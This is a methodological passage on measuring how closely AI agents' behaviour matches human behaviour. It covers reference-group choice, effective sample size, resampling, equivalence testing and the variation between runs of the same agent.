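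Kümmerer and Bethge (2021), in *State-of-the-Art in Human Scanpath Prediction*, showed that a wrong model of how people's eyes move over an image can score better than the true one. In their simulation, viewers look at four objects in a fixed order but sometimes jump to a random one. A model that never jumps scored 7–8% better on similarity than the process that produced the data. Two viewers often jump at different moments, so they differ from each other more than either differs from the fixed order. A ratio below one may therefore mean that an agent is too regular.

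Keeping only the best of several generated runs can also hide how often a model fails. If half of a model's runs are nonsense and the researcher keeps the closest of eight, all eight will be nonsense only once in 256 attempts, so the failures will hardly affect the score.

Kümmerer and Bethge recommend a teacher-forced test instead, scored by the probability that the model gives to each next step.

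### Which people to compare with

The result also depends on whose runs are in the reference. COGENT's comparison counted agents' failed runs but only people's successful ones. Chi and colleagues therefore repeated it on the 14 tasks that COGENT, the standard agent and the prompted agent all completed. The ratios were 1.99, 1.92 and 2.31, so the failures don't explain why the agents were so far from people. However, these tasks may be easier than the rest, and the intervals are wide because there are only 14 tasks.

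The human runs came from *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026), which covers eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people. The sighted group relied mainly on the mouse and the other group mainly on the keyboard. People also differed within each group. To edit text, some sighted people used menus, some used shortcuts and others dragged the text. Some blind and low-vision people moved through a page item by item, while others jumped around it with shortcuts.

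Restricting an agent to the keyboard did not make it a good stand-in for someone using a screen reader. The restriction lowered the success rate of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 78.3% to 41.7%, and Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found that its runs failed to capture much of how people use screen readers.

The reference group's experience also matters. An agent could match the expert programmers in the terminal study and still predict poorly where beginners get lost.

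Culture can matter too, especially in games about fairness. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compares models with published human results, which come mostly from Western samples. In one game, a player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Suppose people in one country usually offer half and those in another offer 30%. An agent that offers 40% would match the combined average but be unusual in both countries.

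Averaging can also create a pattern that nobody follows. Suppose five people discover the best option in a game at rounds 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and each always chooses it from then on. The share of people choosing it rises in small steps, so the average looks like gradual learning. An agent that slowly becomes more likely to choose the option could match this average closely, even though every person changed all at once. Lining up the runs at the round where each person switched would reveal the difference.

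If an agent is meant to imitate a particular person, a better baseline is how consistently that person repeats their choices. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that built simulations of 1,000 people from interviews. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the same people did two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations got 68% right. This baseline is harder to use for games and software tasks, because people learn from their first attempt.

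### How much evidence a set of runs contains

Once the researcher has chosen the people, the next problem is deciding whether a gap could be due to chance. A formula shows how much evidence is lost when many of the choices come from the same person. If *N* people make *m* choices each, and any two choices by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent choices is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

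If 20 people play 100 rounds each and the correlation between choices by the same person is 0.1, the effective sample size is 2,000/10.9, or about 183. A correlation of 0.1 can reflect substantial differences between people. We would get it if half of them chose option A 34% of the time and the other half chose it 66% of the time.

Suppose these 20 people chose A in half of all rounds. Treating the 2,000 choices as independent would give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, while the correct margin is about 7. An agent that chose A 55% of the time would appear to differ reliably from people under the 2-point margin but not under the 7-point margin.

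Recording more rounds from the same people adds little information. With 1,000 rounds each, the 20 people would still provide only as much information as 198 independent choices. Forty people with 50 rounds each would provide as much as 339, although the total number of choices is still 2,000.

The formula assumes that any two choices by a person are equally correlated, but neighbouring choices in a game are often more alike than distant ones. Resampling whole people, a form of *bootstrap*, avoids this assumption. The researcher draws 20 people at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each person's rounds. The researcher recalculates the result for thousands of such draws and uses the range of the middle 95% of results as the interval.

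If the conclusion is meant to apply to other tasks, the researcher should resample tasks too. Hu and colleagues resampled programs, tasks, people and agent runs. Chi and colleagues resampled tasks but not people, so their intervals don't show how much the results might change with different users.

Resampling people can bias results that involve distances between pairs. A sample of six people drawn with replacement will often include someone twice, and the distance between the two copies is zero. If the researcher keeps these pairs, a true baseline of 0.30 will come out at 0.25 on average.

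Small groups also limit the *permutation test* described earlier, which shuffles whole runs between people and the agent. With six people and three complete series of agent runs, there are only 84 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible *p*-value is about 0.012. With three of each, it is 0.05, however much the agent differs from people.

### Choosing measures in advance

Results can change with the measure, so a researcher who tries many measures can usually find one that supports a preferred conclusion. If 20 independent measures each have a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't there, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Someone hoping to show a match can describe the steps more and more coarsely until the agent and people look alike.

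In the tests of COGENT's components, for example, simplifying the component that sets intentions seemed to improve prediction by 1.4 points, with an interval that excluded zero. But this was one of ten comparisons. After Chi and colleagues corrected for that, the *p*-value was 0.16, so the improvement could easily have been due to chance.

One remedy is to write down the measures, the level of description and the rules for excluding runs before looking at the results. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) does this with findings from published experiments. For each finding, it uses the same fixed analysis to compare an agent's responses with people's, which also shows where the two agree and differ.

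### Testing for a match

A small study may miss even a large difference between an agent and people, so failing to find one is not evidence that they match. An *equivalence test* assumes that the agent and people differ by at least a chosen margin, and looks for evidence against that assumption. The usual version amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

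Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points. These are possible results:

| 90% interval for the difference | Evidence of a difference? | Evidence of a match? |
|---|---|---|
| −7 to +9 | No | No |
| −1 to +3 | No | Yes |
| +1 to +3 | Yes | Yes |
| +6 to +10 | Yes | No |

In the third row, the agent and people differ, but by less than the margin. The margin should therefore reflect how the researcher plans to use the agent. A 3-point gap may not matter for choosing between two page designs, but it could matter for estimating how many customers will abandon a payment. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) requires the researcher to set the margin in advance and to use a model's estimates in place of human data only if they pass the test.

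A comparison with the 20 people, at 100 rounds each, could not pass this test, because the 90% interval would extend about 6 points in each direction even if the observed difference were zero. Passing would take at least 30 people at 100 rounds each, and more if the agent's own rate is uncertain.

Bin Tareaf applied equivalence tests to a repeated game in which four players decide how much of their 20 points to put into a shared pot. People typically give about half at first and less as the game goes on. In the first round, 8 of 11 models matched people's contributions within the margin, but none did by the end of the game, so testing only the first round would have missed the difference between most of the models and people.

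Matching people on some results also doesn't guarantee matching them on others. Hullman and colleagues cite a study that used language models to repeat 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A researcher who checked only the experiments where people had shown an effect would have missed this.

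### Variation on the agent's side

Comparisons also need a baseline for agents, because two runs of the same agent can differ. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) repeatedly took separate sets of 25 runs and compared how often each kind of behaviour occurred in them. The typical Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets from the same agent was 0.060 to 0.069, while different agents were 0.149 to 0.244 apart. With samples of this size, a distance of 0.06 between an agent and people would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference.

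Repeating runs with a single prompt, however many times, shows only how much behaviour varies under that prompt. Bin Tareaf also changed how several games were presented without changing their rules. Listing the two possible actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 points.

Such large effects were uncommon. Changing only how the information was presented affected behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing the content or set-up, such as by giving the agent a selfish character or a shorter memory, affected it in 56 of 111. People might respond to changes in content or set-up too, so an agent's response to them isn't necessarily a fault. The study didn't give people the reworded versions, so we don't know how much the order of the actions would have affected them.

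Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, examined how much of an agent's behaviour comes from the model. They collected 345,667 published agent runs and analysed 27,803 of them, covering 80 models and 50 harnesses. For each run they calculated 318 features, such as how often the agent planned, which behaviour followed which, and how often it used words like "we". They then removed the average effects of task type and harness.

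Only 79 features were stable within a type of task, consistent across types and reliably different between models. Even for these, most of the remaining variation was between runs of the same model. The model accounted for 10% to 36% of the variation in action features and 11% to 49% in language features.

Besides randomness, the remaining variation includes differences between individual tasks of the same type, and cases where a harness affects one model more than another. Zhao and colleagues had already removed the average effects of task type and harness, so the percentages don't show how much of the total variation is due to the model.

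The figures for actions are less certain than those for language because a language model labelled the actions. Its labels agreed only weakly with a person's on the 56 steps that both labelled (a kappa of 0.30). Random errors would make the models look more alike than they are, but a model's writing style might also have influenced the labels, which would make the models look more different.

An average of several runs measures a model's behaviour more reliably than a single run. If differences between models account for 20% of the variation in a feature between single runs, they account for about 71% of the variation between averages of ten independent runs. Ten runs of one task in one harness would not achieve this, because they would share whatever is peculiar to that task and harness.
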